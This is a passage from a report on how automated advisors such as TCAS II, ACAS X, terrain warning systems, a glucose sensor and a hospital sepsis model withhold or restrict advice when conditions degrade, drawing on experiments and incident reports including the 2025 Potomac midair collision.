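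*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Controllers looked for conflicts between aircraft with an aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. They did slightly worse with the aid that missed conflicts, but the difference was only a marginal trend. They did much worse with either of these aids than with a reliable one.

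A restriction can lose its benefit if the user misreads the system's silence. In the ship example, withholding manoeuvre advice in radar clutter raised the navigator's accuracy by 8 percentage points. If the navigator took the silence to mean that no manoeuvre was necessary, and accuracy fell by more than 8 points as a result, giving the bad advice would have been better than withholding it.

The mammography result does not apply directly to a well-designed restriction. A missing mark meant that the program had analyzed the area and found nothing worth marking, whereas a withheld instruction means that the advisor is giving no judgment. The two look identical only if the screen is blank in both cases. An explicit message distinguishes them, but neither of these experiments tested one.

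The risk also depends on the type of advice. An operator who asks for a valve setting and gets none will notice the refusal, but one who is waiting for an alarm cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or the alarm has been disabled. Unrequested warnings are therefore the most dangerous advice to withhold silently, even though they leave more of the decision to the user than instructions do. This is another reason not to build the permitted set by removing the most directive advice first.

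### When nobody notices the change

A message helps only if the user reads and understands it, which airline pilots do not always do. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed speed, and it sometimes switches between them automatically. A small text label on the main display shows the current mode. Psychologists call it mode confusion when a pilot is wrong about which mode the autopilot is in.

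In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator and recorded where they looked. The pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

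These were professionals with extensive training on the displays. An advisor that changes which kinds of advice it may give would add one more status for its operator to track, probably with less practice than these professionals had. The operator would have to notice the label among alarms and other readings just when something has gone wrong.

Missing a change in an advisor is less directly dangerous than missing one in an autopilot, because the advisor does not control the plant, but it can still cause harm in at least two ways. The operator may take silence to mean that all is well, as some mammography readers seem to have done. The operator may also keep acting on an earlier instruction. If the advisor displayed "open the valve to 55 percent" two minutes before it flagged the meter, the operator may still plan to open the valve after the instruction disappears from the screen. A system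 could address this by announcing that the earlier instruction no longer holds, instead of only hiding it.

Frequent switching would make the problem worse, because each switch is one more that people could miss. Hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for withdrawing and restoring advice, reduces the number of switches, but it also keeps good advice hidden for longer after the fault has cleared.

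### Showing how reliable the aid is now

A designer could instead leave the recommendation in place and show how far to trust it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

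Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. They used the display to get at least some indication of whether a particular recommendation was good, which they couldn't get from knowing only the aid's overall reliability.

This is good evidence for telling users about the current condition. It is also the strongest experimental evidence for an alternative to restriction, because the pilots received the information and kept the advice. On the ship, manoeuvre advice is worth offering even in clutter if the navigator rejects enough of the wrong recommendations. A confidence display is a way to help navigators do that. Pilots in the experiment became more selective, but no group had its recommendations withheld at low confidence, so the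 experiment can't show whether displaying confidence or withholding advice would have prevented more stalls.

A confidence display and a restriction both depend on a correct estimate of reliability. If the monitor misses a failed flow meter, the display shows high confidence beside a bad instruction, and the operator may follow it more readily than they would without the display. If the monitor raises a false alarm, a restriction withholds sound advice, while a display gives the advice a low rating but still lets the operator use it.

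Time pressure could favour restriction. To use a low confidence rating, a person has to read it, weigh it against the advice and come up with an alternative. If rejecting advice is as demanding as Lehner and colleagues assumed, removing an unreliable recommendation may be better than labelling it. But the pilots in the icing experiment benefited from the display even under time pressure, which suggests that a simple display is quick enough to use in some emergencies.

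### Few experiments change the type of advice

Designers have traditionally fixed the type and level of automation, and *What to Automate* (2013) blames much of automation's unexpected harm on that practice. Most experiments also fix the kind of advice, so each participant works with either status information or commands, or with either highlights or recommendations, for the whole session. This prevents experience with one kind of advice from influencing how a person uses the other. However, it also prevents researchers from observing the change from one to the other, when mode confusion and the loss of recommendations would matter.

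An experiment that keeps the type of display fixed can show that status displays are safer than command displays if the aid is sometimes wrong. A designer could respond by never offering commands. To justify offering them in good conditions and withdrawing them in bad ones, the designer also needs to know that people still benefit from the commands, notice when the commands stop, recover quickly, and use them sensibly again when they return.

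Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, argue for support that changes with the situation. Earlier studies had found that how people make judgements and decisions varies with context, and that time limits are a major influence, so a single method of support would not suit many situations. Their argument concerns what the user needs, whereas an advisory output restriction responds to what the system can reliably provide. A support system could need to adapt to both, and the two can conflict when a rushed user wants an instruction that a damaged sensor has made unreliable.

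Research on adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during a task, gives some reason for caution about switching advice on and off. In one comparison, people adapted better when the changing part was gathering information or carrying out actions than when it was analysis or decision-making. Diagnoses and recommendations belong to the second group. Changing the allocation still had better results than working entirely by hand, so the difficulty does not rule out switching.

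Some of the newer experiments change the help people receive during the task. In the chess games, help came and went, but it stopped because the critical moment had passed, not because the advice had become unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' combined version, the advice changed when an emergency began, and fewer pilots overlooked the traffic than with the version that gave recommendations but no support in normal flight. This result is encouraging for a system that changes its advice, but the change added recommendations, and the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

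A direct test would give everyone the same reliable advisor until they were used to it, and then break a sensor without telling them. One group would go on receiving recommendations as before. Another would see them with a current reliability rating, a third would lose them with an explanation, and a fourth would lose them without one. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show how much the explanation matters. Comparing the second and third would show whether removing a recommendation is any better than labelling it. The experiment would also have to continue after the sensor was repaired, because people who have lost the recommendations once may ignore them when they return, or may trust them more because the system has shown that it withholds bad ones. The second reaction is plausible because Noti and Chen's participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate far more often when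 it appeared selectively.

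## Systems in use: aircraft warnings and a medical device

Airline pilots have used the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) for more than thirty years. It warns them about nearby aircraft and, when a collision seems likely, issues instructions to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. As the aircraft approaches the runway on every landing, TCAS II phases out these instructions but keeps showing the traffic.

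TCAS II uses no machine learning. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, describes it as rule-based. Engineers wrote fixed thresholds for time, distance and height into TCAS II, so it is a better model for withdrawing advice than for finding out which advice from a learned system has become unreliable.

### Where to look and how to manoeuvre

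TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. It uses the replies to determine each aircraft's distance, approximate direction and, usually, altitude. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. If that time and the vertical gap are both small enough, it issues an advisory.

A traffic advisory shows pilots where to look for another aircraft. They hear "Traffic, traffic", and the symbol for the other aircraft turns yellow or amber. They should try to find it by eye and prepare for an instruction, but they should not manoeuvre on the traffic advisory alone. A resolution advisory tells them how to manoeuvre, for example "Climb, climb", and the display shows which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. Some resolution advisories only rule out a manoeuvre, such as climbing. If both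 aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down.

The thresholds are shorter at low heights. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, they are 25 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 seconds for a resolution advisory, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). Two aircraft closing at 240 knots would be 1.7 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory and 1 at the resolution advisory.

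The traffic advisory works much like the attention signal in the chess experiment, and the resolution advisory like the action signal. But pilots have far less freedom than the chess players. They should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and a resolution advisory overrides an air traffic controller's instructions. The FAA allows a crew to disregard a resolution advisory if following it would be unsafe, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. EUROCONTROL accepts only the safety exception, because pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be responding to an advisory of their own. Some autopilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

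The FAA states that TCAS II does not reduce the crew's authority, which is formally true, but a resolution advisory leaves the crew little discretion. When the system stops giving these advisories, the pilots must make most of the decision themselves, within seconds.

### One approach to landing

As an airliner descends towards a runway at, say, 700 feet per minute, TCAS II withdraws its advice in stages. At 1,450 feet above the ground, it stops offering "increase descent", which would steepen a descent that an earlier advisory had already ordered. About 39 seconds later, at 1,000 feet, it stops offering "descend". About nine seconds after that, at 900 feet, it stops giving resolution advisories altogether, including "climb". At 400 feet, about 34 seconds before touchdown, it also stops giving voice alerts for traffic, though the display can still mark the traffic.

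These heights apply to a descending aircraft. When an aircraft is climbing, the system resumes each kind of advice 200 feet higher.

| Advice | Height in the FAA's circular | Stops when descending | Returns when climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase descent" | 1,450 feet | 1,450 feet | 1,650 feet |
| "Descend" | 1,100 feet | 1,000 feet | 1,200 feet |
| All resolution advisories | 1,000 feet | 900 feet | 1,100 feet |
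| Voice alerts for traffic | 500 feet | 400 feet | 600 feet |

The last two columns apply EUROCONTROL's rule, which subtracts 100 feet from the nominal height for a descending aircraft and adds 100 feet for a climbing one. The FAA also gives a margin of 100 feet either way. Its figure for "increase descent" seems to include that margin, since EUROCONTROL's nominal height for that advisory is 1,550 feet. The other three nominal heights are the same in both sources.

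The gap between the two columns is hysteresis. With a single threshold of 1,000 feet, an aircraft flying level at about that height over hilly ground would lose its resolution advisories over each hill and regain them over each valley. With hysteresis, two aircraft at 1,000 feet can have different permitted sets, because one that descended to that height keeps its resolution advisories and one that climbed to it does not have them yet.

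This arrangement delays both the withdrawal and the return of advice. Quick withdrawal seemed safer for advice that depends on a doubtful sensor, but here the height reading is not in doubt, and engineers can allow for the margin when they set the nominal heights.

If a resolution advisory is active when the aircraft passes one of these heights, TCAS II replaces it with a weaker one in the same direction. "Increase descent" becomes "descend", and "descend" becomes "monitor vertical speed", which only forbids a climb. At the height where all resolution advisories stop, TCAS II replaces any remaining one with a silent traffic advisory.

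A resolution advisory normally ends with the words "Clear of conflict". TCAS II leaves them out when a height limit has ended the advisory, because the other aircraft may still be a threat. This avoids a false all-clear, but pilots have to notice that the words are missing. EUROCONTROL advises them to keep watching the traffic and ask the controller for help. The display also shows a small "TA ONLY" label in white or cyan, like a routine status message. Pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment often missed changes to labels like this. The height limits apply on every approach, so crews can learn to expect them, but they would not be prepared in this way for a restriction that follows a sensor failure.

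The condition monitor for these limits is the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. Official descriptions disagree about what happens when it is unavailable. According to the FAA, TCAS II goes into standby or fails, so it gives no advice. *Low level events* (2016), an issue of EUROCONTROL's newsletter ACAS II Bulletin, describes a system that keeps working but sets ground level to −100,000 feet, so no height limit applies. EUROCONTROL's guide contains both versions.

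They may refer to different situations. A radio altimeter gives no valid reading at cruising height, so treating the ground as far away is correct there. But if the altimeter fails during an approach, the same assumption could let TCAS II issue a descend instruction near the ground, while switching to standby would leave the crew without traffic warnings. Any system that restricts its advice needs a default for when its condition monitor stops reporting, and both of these defaults carry risks.

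### Unsafe manoeuvres, missing data and competing warnings

Proximity to the ground is only one of the reasons TCAS II withholds a resolution advisory.

| Reason | What disappears | What the system still does | What the pilot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manoeuvre would be unsafe near the ground | Downward instructions, then all resolution advisories | Tracks traffic and issues traffic advisories | Continue the approach, look for the traffic, and keep clear of it once in sight |
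| The other aircraft reports no altitude | Resolution advisories against that aircraft | Tracks its distance and direction, and may issue a traffic advisory | Look for it, without manoeuvring on the display alone |
| A terrain, wind-shear or stall warning has priority | All resolution advisories and the traffic voice alerts | Tracks traffic and shows traffic advisories | Follow the other warning |

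Near the ground, "descend" might still be the best way to avoid the other aircraft, but descending could take the crew's own aircraft into the terrain. In terms of the offer-or-withhold rule, the advice is as accurate as it was higher up, but following it could do much more harm.

TCAS II also stops saying "climb" near the ground, which that reason doesn't explain. EUROCONTROL says the limits are also meant to avoid distracting the crew during critical phases of flight. A false "climb" at 800 feet would probably make a crew abandon a landing unnecessarily. The designers judged that this risk outweighed the protection lost. ACAS II Bulletin reports an example of that loss, in which a Fokker F27 passed 0.14 nautical miles from a light aircraft while the height limit blocked its resolution advisory. TCAS II can also withhold "climb" at high altitude or with the flaps set for landing, if the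 aircraft could not climb fast enough to comply.

When the other aircraft reports no altitude, TCAS II can't determine whether the crew should fly over or under it, so any vertical instruction would be a guess. It still has the distance and direction, which are enough to show pilots where to look. For this warning, it assumes that the other aircraft is at the same height, which is the worst case. TCAS II thus combines two responses to poor data from the earlier reactor example, warning more readily and withholding the instruction. ACAS II Bulletin describes one crew who received only such a traffic advisory, saw the other aircraft and climbed clear of it, but in the Fokker's case neither pilot saw the other.

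Above 15,500 feet, TCAS II does not show aircraft that don't report their altitude. Neither the FAA nor EUROCONTROL explains this limit. The reason is presumably that few such aircraft fly that high, so most of those in radio range would be far below and warnings about them would usually be false.

When TCAS II lacks a threat's direction, it can still issue a resolution advisory, because a crew can climb over a threat without knowing whether it is to the left or right. It shows the threat as a line of text because it can't place it on the map. As at the reactor, whether each kind of advice remains available depends on the inputs it needs. Direction is also the least accurate of the measurements, with errors of up to 30 degrees on the traffic display, and TCAS II never tells pilots to turn.

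A crew can't obey "pull up" and "descend" at once, so TCAS II gives terrain and wind-shear warnings priority over its own resolution advisories. When one of these warnings sounds, TCAS II cancels any active advisory and gives no new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends. The cancelled advisory may be accurate and safe to follow on its own. A plant with several advisors would need a similar ranking, and the ranking would have to be right for every combination of faults.

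Of these reasons, only missing altitude data is strictly a loss of reliability. The long service record of TCAS II is good evidence that pilots can work with a system whose advice changes, but much of that record concerns manoeuvres that are dangerous for reasons other than lost reliability.

Crews can also impose the restriction themselves by selecting a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The FAA suggests this for some emergencies and in-flight failures, for take-offs towards traffic the crew can already see, and at airports where unwanted resolution advisories are common. The pilot then has to monitor the conditions and remember to switch back. The FAA asks crews to switch back as soon as possible and to use the full mode as much as they can, because the restricted mode gives less protection.

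### Choosing the advisory with the lowest cost

ACAS Xa, a newer collision avoidance system in the ACAS X family, uses familiar displays and nearly the same advisories, but it chooses which advisory to give differently. In March 2022, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted international provisions for the ACAS X family through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*.

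TCAS II projects one future path for each aircraft. ACAS Xa assigns probabilities to many possible positions and speeds, to allow for sensor errors and for what the other pilot might do. During development, engineers used a model of how aircraft move to compute the cost of each possible advisory in each situation. Advisories that are likely to end in a collision cost a lot, and unnecessary disruption costs less. The system stores these "offline" costs in a table. Once a second during flight, it looks them up, adds "online" costs for current circumstances such as height, and selects the action with the lowest total. In simplified form,

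total cost of action *a* = Σ *b*(*s*)·*C*(*s*, *a*) + *K*(*a*)

where *b*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, *C*(*s*, *a*) is the offline cost of the action in that situation, and *K*(*a*) is the online cost.

Suppose that an aircraft is descending, and that there is an 80% chance that another aircraft is slightly above it and a 20% chance that the other aircraft is slightly below. In this invented example, "descend" costs 10 if the other aircraft is above and 90 if it is below, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26. "Do not climb" costs 30 if the other aircraft is above and 60 if it is below, so its expected cost is 36. "Climb" costs 85 and 15 in the same two cases, so its expected cost is 71. Giving no resolution advisory costs 70 in either case. An online cost of 10,000 rules out an advisory.

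| Action | Cost at 3,000 feet | Cost at 950 feet | Cost at 850 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Descend" | 26 | 10,026 | 10,026 |
| "Do not climb" | 36 | 36 | 10,036 |
| "Climb" | 71 | 71 | 10,071 |
| No resolution advisory | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Chosen action | "Descend" | "Do not climb" | No resolution advisory |

At 950 feet, the added penalty rules out "descend", so the system selects the next best option. Designers therefore do not need to write a separate rule for replacing each banned advisory.

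Poor data can change the advice even when no instruction is banned. If the altitude measurements became so uncertain that the other aircraft was equally likely to be above or below, "descend" and "climb" would each have a penalty of 50 and "do not climb" would have a penalty of 45. At 3,000 feet, the system would now choose the weaker instruction. This is an alternative to an advisory output restriction because the system accounts for the uncertainty when it chooses an instruction. It works only if the probabilities are right. If an altimeter is wrong by 500 feet and the model of sensor errors gives such an error almost no probability, a strong instruction in the wrong direction will have the lowest penalty.

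The FAA states that ACAS Xa treats low heights, missing altitudes and higher-priority warnings in the same way as TCAS II, rather than relying on costs alone. At low heights, the added costs therefore reproduce TCAS II's fixed limits. A smaller added cost could discourage an advisory near the ground without forbidding it, but pilots would then find it harder to predict when the advice would stop.

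One optional feature of ACAS Xa labels a restriction more clearly than TCAS II does. Some aircraft broadcast their position but have no working transponder. ACAS Xa can issue a traffic advisory against them but never a resolution advisory, because it cannot coordinate manoeuvres with them. It marks these aircraft with a different symbol so that the crew knows in advance not to wait for a resolution advisory.

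A related system, ACAS Xo, can restrict advice about a particular aircraft instead of a particular type of advice. On parallel approaches, where another aircraft may be close by design, the crew can select one aircraft they have in sight and suppress all advisories about it, while other aircraft still trigger advisories. The suppression ends automatically if the selected aircraft is moving away and is more than 6 nautical miles to the side, and it pauses if a second aircraft joins the conflict. According to EUROCONTROL, Europe has not yet approved procedures for using this feature.

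### Terrain warnings when the position is uncertain

Terrain warning systems, which take priority over TCAS II, restrict their advice when they lack reliable data. Their older alerts rely mainly on the radio altimeter and warn when an aircraft descends too fast for its height, when the ground below rises quickly, or when the aircraft is too low with its wheels or flaps up. A radio altimeter measures only the height above the ground directly below, so these alerts can come late if the aircraft is flying towards a steep mountain.

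Modern systems add look-ahead alerts by comparing the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored terrain map. These alerts can come about a minute before a collision, which is 2.5 nautical miles away at 150 knots. They depend on knowing where the aircraft is. If its estimated position is a mile too far to one side, the system may be checking the wrong valley, and could miss a ridge in the aircraft's path or give a false warning.

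When the estimated position accuracy becomes too poor, the system stops the look-ahead alerts, removes the terrain map from the display and shows the crew that the function is unavailable. The radio-altimeter alerts continue because they do not use the map. This is a closer precedent for restricting advice under degraded conditions than the height limits in TCAS II, because the restriction responds to a degraded input and affects only the functions that depend on it.

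The message helps keep the crew from assuming that the terrain ahead is clear because no alert has sounded. A pilot who knows that the look-ahead function has stopped can climb to a safe altitude or check the chart. The remaining alerts cannot replace these precautions because they warn late about steep terrain, which is why the look-ahead function was added.

The restriction also depends on an estimate of position accuracy, which a navigation receiver normally supplies. Weak satellite signals lower that estimate, but a convincing false signal may leave it high. According to EUROCONTROL, jamming or imitating satellite navigation signals can also cause false terrain warnings that suppress resolution advisories. TCAS II then withholds good advice because the terrain warning system has priority over it, even when that system has bad data.

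### A glucose sensor that is too new for dosing

Some medical devices can show a reading without recommending that the user act on it. The FreeStyle Libre 14 day, which US regulators approved in 2018, is a sensor for people with diabetes. It sits on the arm and estimates blood sugar from the fluid under the skin. Users normally rely on its readings to decide how much insulin to take, without a finger-prick blood test.

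Abbott's glucose sensor is less accurate when newly applied. It gives no readings for the first hour. From then until the twelfth hour, it shows readings with a symbol that means "check blood glucose", and Abbott's US manual tells users not to make treatment decisions from a reading without confirming it with a blood test. After twelve hours, the symbol disappears and users can rely on the readings for dosing.

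The device doesn't calculate a dose, so Abbott can only withhold its approval for using the number to choose one. The number stays on the screen, and users can still dose based on it. This makes the restriction weaker than the one in TCAS II, which removes the instruction itself. A user who sees a high reading and has no test strips nearby may well ignore the symbol.

The condition monitor is only a clock, so it always identifies a new sensor but cannot detect one that comes loose on the fifth day. Catching such faults depends on the user, who should, according to the manual, do a blood test when symptoms do not match the readings.

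Withholding approval does little harm here, because the blood test is independent of the sensor and takes about a minute. In terms of the offer-or-withhold rule, a user with a test strip makes good decisions without the sensor. A pilot at 900 feet with another aircraft approaching in haze has no comparable fallback. Designers can sometimes make a restriction less harmful by providing a fallback like the blood test instead of improving the advice.

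### What monitoring in service can show

Aviation authorities have collected data on collision avoidance advisories since the 1990s, from pilots' reports and radar recordings. EUROCONTROL reports that more than two-thirds of resolution advisories in Europe occur while the aircraft still meet the controllers' minimum separation. Most occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off at its assigned altitude. TCAS II detects a fast climb towards another aircraft but has no information that the autopilot is set to level off 1,000 feet below it.

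Pilots and controllers often call these advisories a nuisance, but the figures don't show that two-thirds are unnecessary. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, so two aircraft on course to collide can still be properly separated when it sounds. ICAO's definition of a nuisance depends on what would have happened without the system. At higher altitudes, for example, an advisory is a nuisance if the aircraft would never have been within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time. Once a crew has followed the advisory, nobody observes that outcome, and the record can show two aircraft passing safely whether or not the advisory was needed.

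Monitoring can show more directly that people misunderstand an advisory. An earlier version of TCAS II issued the advisory "adjust vertical speed", which always meant "reduce vertical speed". The FAA reports incidents in which crews increased it instead and made the conflict worse. The next version replaced the phrase with "level off". Incident reports were enough to reveal the problem because the right response was known in advance. Measuring how much the new wording helped would be harder because other parts of the system changed at the same time.

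The data are also incomplete for the height limits, because TCAS II gives no resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. A count of advisories therefore leaves out the cases the restriction affected. There is no comparison group, because airliners with TCAS II share the same limits. Even a complete count of close encounters near runways would not show how many the missing advisories could have prevented, or how many crews they would have led to fly towards the ground or make needless go-arounds.

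Simulation can partly replace the comparison group. ACAS II Bulletin describes an airliner whose crew ignored a "climb" advisory and passed a helicopter with 75 feet of vertical separation. In a reconstruction, a correct response produced 579 feet. Researchers could apply the same method to recorded approaches, simulating each one with and without the height limit. The results would depend on how they assumed pilots would respond to an instruction that no pilot has received from the system at that height in normal service.

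## Incident reports: restrictions that failed or had a cost

A system may restrict its advice too late or never, and so keep giving advice that has become unreliable, or it may withhold advice that the user needs. Both errors appear in reports from aviation and medicine, though the evidence ranges from a short notice to a full accident investigation.

### A resolution advisory at about 100 feet

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* (2007) describes a resolution advisory that TCAS II, a collision avoidance system, issued at about 100 feet above the ground. The system normally issues none below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. EUROCONTROL says only that the cause "appears to be related to a radio altimeter data malfunction." TCAS II relies on the radio altimeter to apply these height limits, so the restriction appears to have failed along with the sensor.

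A missing height could have this effect if TCAS II responds by setting ground level at −100,000 feet, as EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* describes, because no height limit would then apply. BCAST's *Eventos em baixa altitude*, a Brazilian safety bulletin, gives the same rule in wording so close to EUROCONTROL's that it adds little independent support. If TCAS II instead went into standby, as the FAA describes, it would have given no advisory.

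A wrong height that looks valid could also explain the event. Depending on the height, the system could give instructions too close to the ground or withhold ones the crew needed. If the altimeter stuck at 2,000 feet during a descent, the system would allow every instruction all the way to the runway. If it stuck at 950 feet, the system would allow "climb" but not "descend." If it stuck at 500 feet, the system would withhold every resolution advisory, even if the aircraft was really at 2,000 feet and needed one.

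EUROCONTROL does not specify whether the height was missing or wrong. A safer default would help if it was missing, but only a comparison with another source, such as a second altimeter, would reveal a wrong height.

The notice also omits which instruction the crew received and whether they followed it. An instruction to climb would probably have led to an unnecessary go-around. An instruction to descend would have been far more dangerous, because an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute covers its last 100 feet in less than nine seconds. The case shows that a height limit can fail when its sensor fails, but not how often this happens or whether such an advisory has ever led a crew to descend towards the ground.

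### The collision near Washington National Airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, a regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the events in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

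The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was approaching from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on a different runway, which meant circling to line up with it. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was 6.5 nautical miles away. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet without having positively identified it, and received permission to keep clear of it by eye. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but a brief radio transmission from the helicopter blocked those words. According to slides from the NTSB (2026), the controller never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter.

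The jet's TCAS II gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. At an ordinary rate of descent, the jet would then have been roughly 500 feet above the river, well below the 900-foot minimum for resolution advisories. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, Wagner (2026) states that TCAS II worked as designed and gave no resolution advisory at that height. The crew was not allowed to manoeuvre on the traffic advisory alone, and saw the helicopter only about one second before impact.

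The advice that remained was of little use because the helicopter was hard to pick out against the city lights and hardly moved across the pilots' view. The NTSB also found that, without a resolution advisory, the crew did not know how serious the conflict was. At higher altitudes, a crew that hears "Traffic, traffic" and nothing more can take some reassurance, because a growing threat would normally bring an instruction, but a crew below 900 feet has to remember that no instruction will come.

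The helicopter had no built-in collision avoidance system. An app on the crew's tablets could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but that warning would have been no more useful to them than one the app withheld. Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not relay the sound.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots keeping clear of each other by eye. It also lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear effectively, the workload in the control tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors. The NTSB did not name the height limit as the cause, and it listed the limitations of the alerting systems on both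 aircraft only as contributing factors.

NTSB investigators then simulated the accident with newer equipment.

| Change in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Jet has ACAS Xa with the present height limits | Traffic advisory comes 8 seconds earlier |
| Jet has ACAS Xa and can receive resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near midair collision falls by more than 90% |
| Helicopter has ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft still in development | Risk of a near midair collision falls by more than 50%, with no change to the jet's limits |

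The final report's summary applies the 90% figure to midair collisions, while Wagner applies it to near midair collisions, which is the more cautious reading. Either way, the simulations start from an encounter in which the crew needed an instruction, so they do not count the unnecessary instructions that crews might receive on other landings. At a descent rate of 700 feet per minute, lowering the limit from 900 to 300 feet would add about 51 seconds to the time in each approach when a resolution advisory could interrupt the landing. Wagner describes the present limits as a compromise meant to minimise nuisance alerts.

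The Board allowed for this uncertainty by asking the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and to require changes to existing aircraft if the lower limits prove safe. It also asked for ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must already carry TCAS, and for traffic symbols that show which way the other aircraft is heading. The accident is strong evidence that the height limit can block an instruction when a crew needs one, but it can't establish where the limit should be, because that depends on how an added instruction would affect all the approaches that ended safely.

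### False terrain warnings from a false position

Terrain warning systems withdraw their look-ahead alerts when the estimated position becomes too inaccurate. Crews usually notice jamming of satellite navigation quickly, because the receiver loses the signal. Spoofing is harder to detect, because a transmitter sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position, which can look valid. When it does, the look-ahead alerts stay on and use the wrong position.

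EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024) reports false "PULL UP" alerts during cruise, descent, approach and landing. In some cases, crews responded with fast, uncoordinated climbs. Because terrain warnings take priority over resolution advisories, these crews lose those advisories while climbing through altitudes where other aircraft may be flying. Another aircraft's system may still warn its own crew, unless spoofing has set off a terrain warning there too. Workshop slides published by ICAO (2026) report that a European task force considers false "PULL UP" alerts the most severe cockpit threat from satellite navigation interference.

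The FAA's *SAFO 24002* (2024), a safety alert for operators, lists "unreliable triggering" of terrain warnings, which could cover both false and missing alerts. According to EASA's revised bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a misleading position may appear later in the flight, for example during the approach, after the aircraft has left the area affected by interference.

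EASA recommends that crews check their position against non-satellite navigation aids, monitor the estimated position uncertainty, and compare satellite time with other clocks. It also advises them to report irregularities to controllers and follow the manufacturer's instructions for suspected spoofing. The crew thus provides a second check on operating conditions, using sources that the spoofed signal cannot directly change. But EASA's recommendations include no general rule for when to disregard a "PULL UP" alert.

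According to the FAA's briefing slides, *GPS Interference*, the pilot must either ignore the alert or carry out the required checklist and evasive manoeuvre. Pilots cannot mute the spoken warnings, and they may be unable to identify the false signal or stop the aircraft from using it. The FAA's accompanying notes leave the response to the pilot's judgement.

Ignoring a true terrain warning could kill everyone on board. Obeying a false one usually does much less harm, though the climb may bring the aircraft close to other aircraft. The rule for reporting possible pedestrians applies here too. If ignoring a true warning does 1,000 times as much harm as obeying a false one, the crew should climb unless the chance that the warning is true is below about 0.1%. If 99 of the last 100 warnings were false, that suggests the next one has about a 1% chance of being true, so the crew should still climb.

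Independent information can justify dismissing a terrain warning. A crew cruising at 35,000 feet can safely do so if its altitude reading is sound, because no mountain is that high. But a crew approaching an airport between mountains at night may have no way to check the warning that is both quick and reliable enough.

Training crews to recognise interference could make this judgement harder. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA's revised guide lists false terrain warnings, time shifts and disagreements about position among the signs of interference. This helps a crew diagnose spoofing, but in an area known for it, crews may mistake a true warning for another symptom. The same guide, as quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), lists mistrust of flight deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses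 to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. False alerts that the system fails to withhold can therefore weaken a crew's response to a later true one.

These bulletins combine many reports, so they are good evidence that the failure recurs in more than one aircraft. But they don't give the number of false alerts or the share of affected flights that had them. EASA stated in July 2026 that it did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would warrant a mandatory directive, but it left open the possibility of issuing one.

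### A sepsis alert switched off

A hospital can also switch off the whole tool. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital's AI governing committee decided to deactivate a model that alerted staff to possible sepsis. The model came from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software. In the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame "spurious alerting" caused by changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis when many patients had fevers from the new virus. One of the letter's authors chairs the committee.

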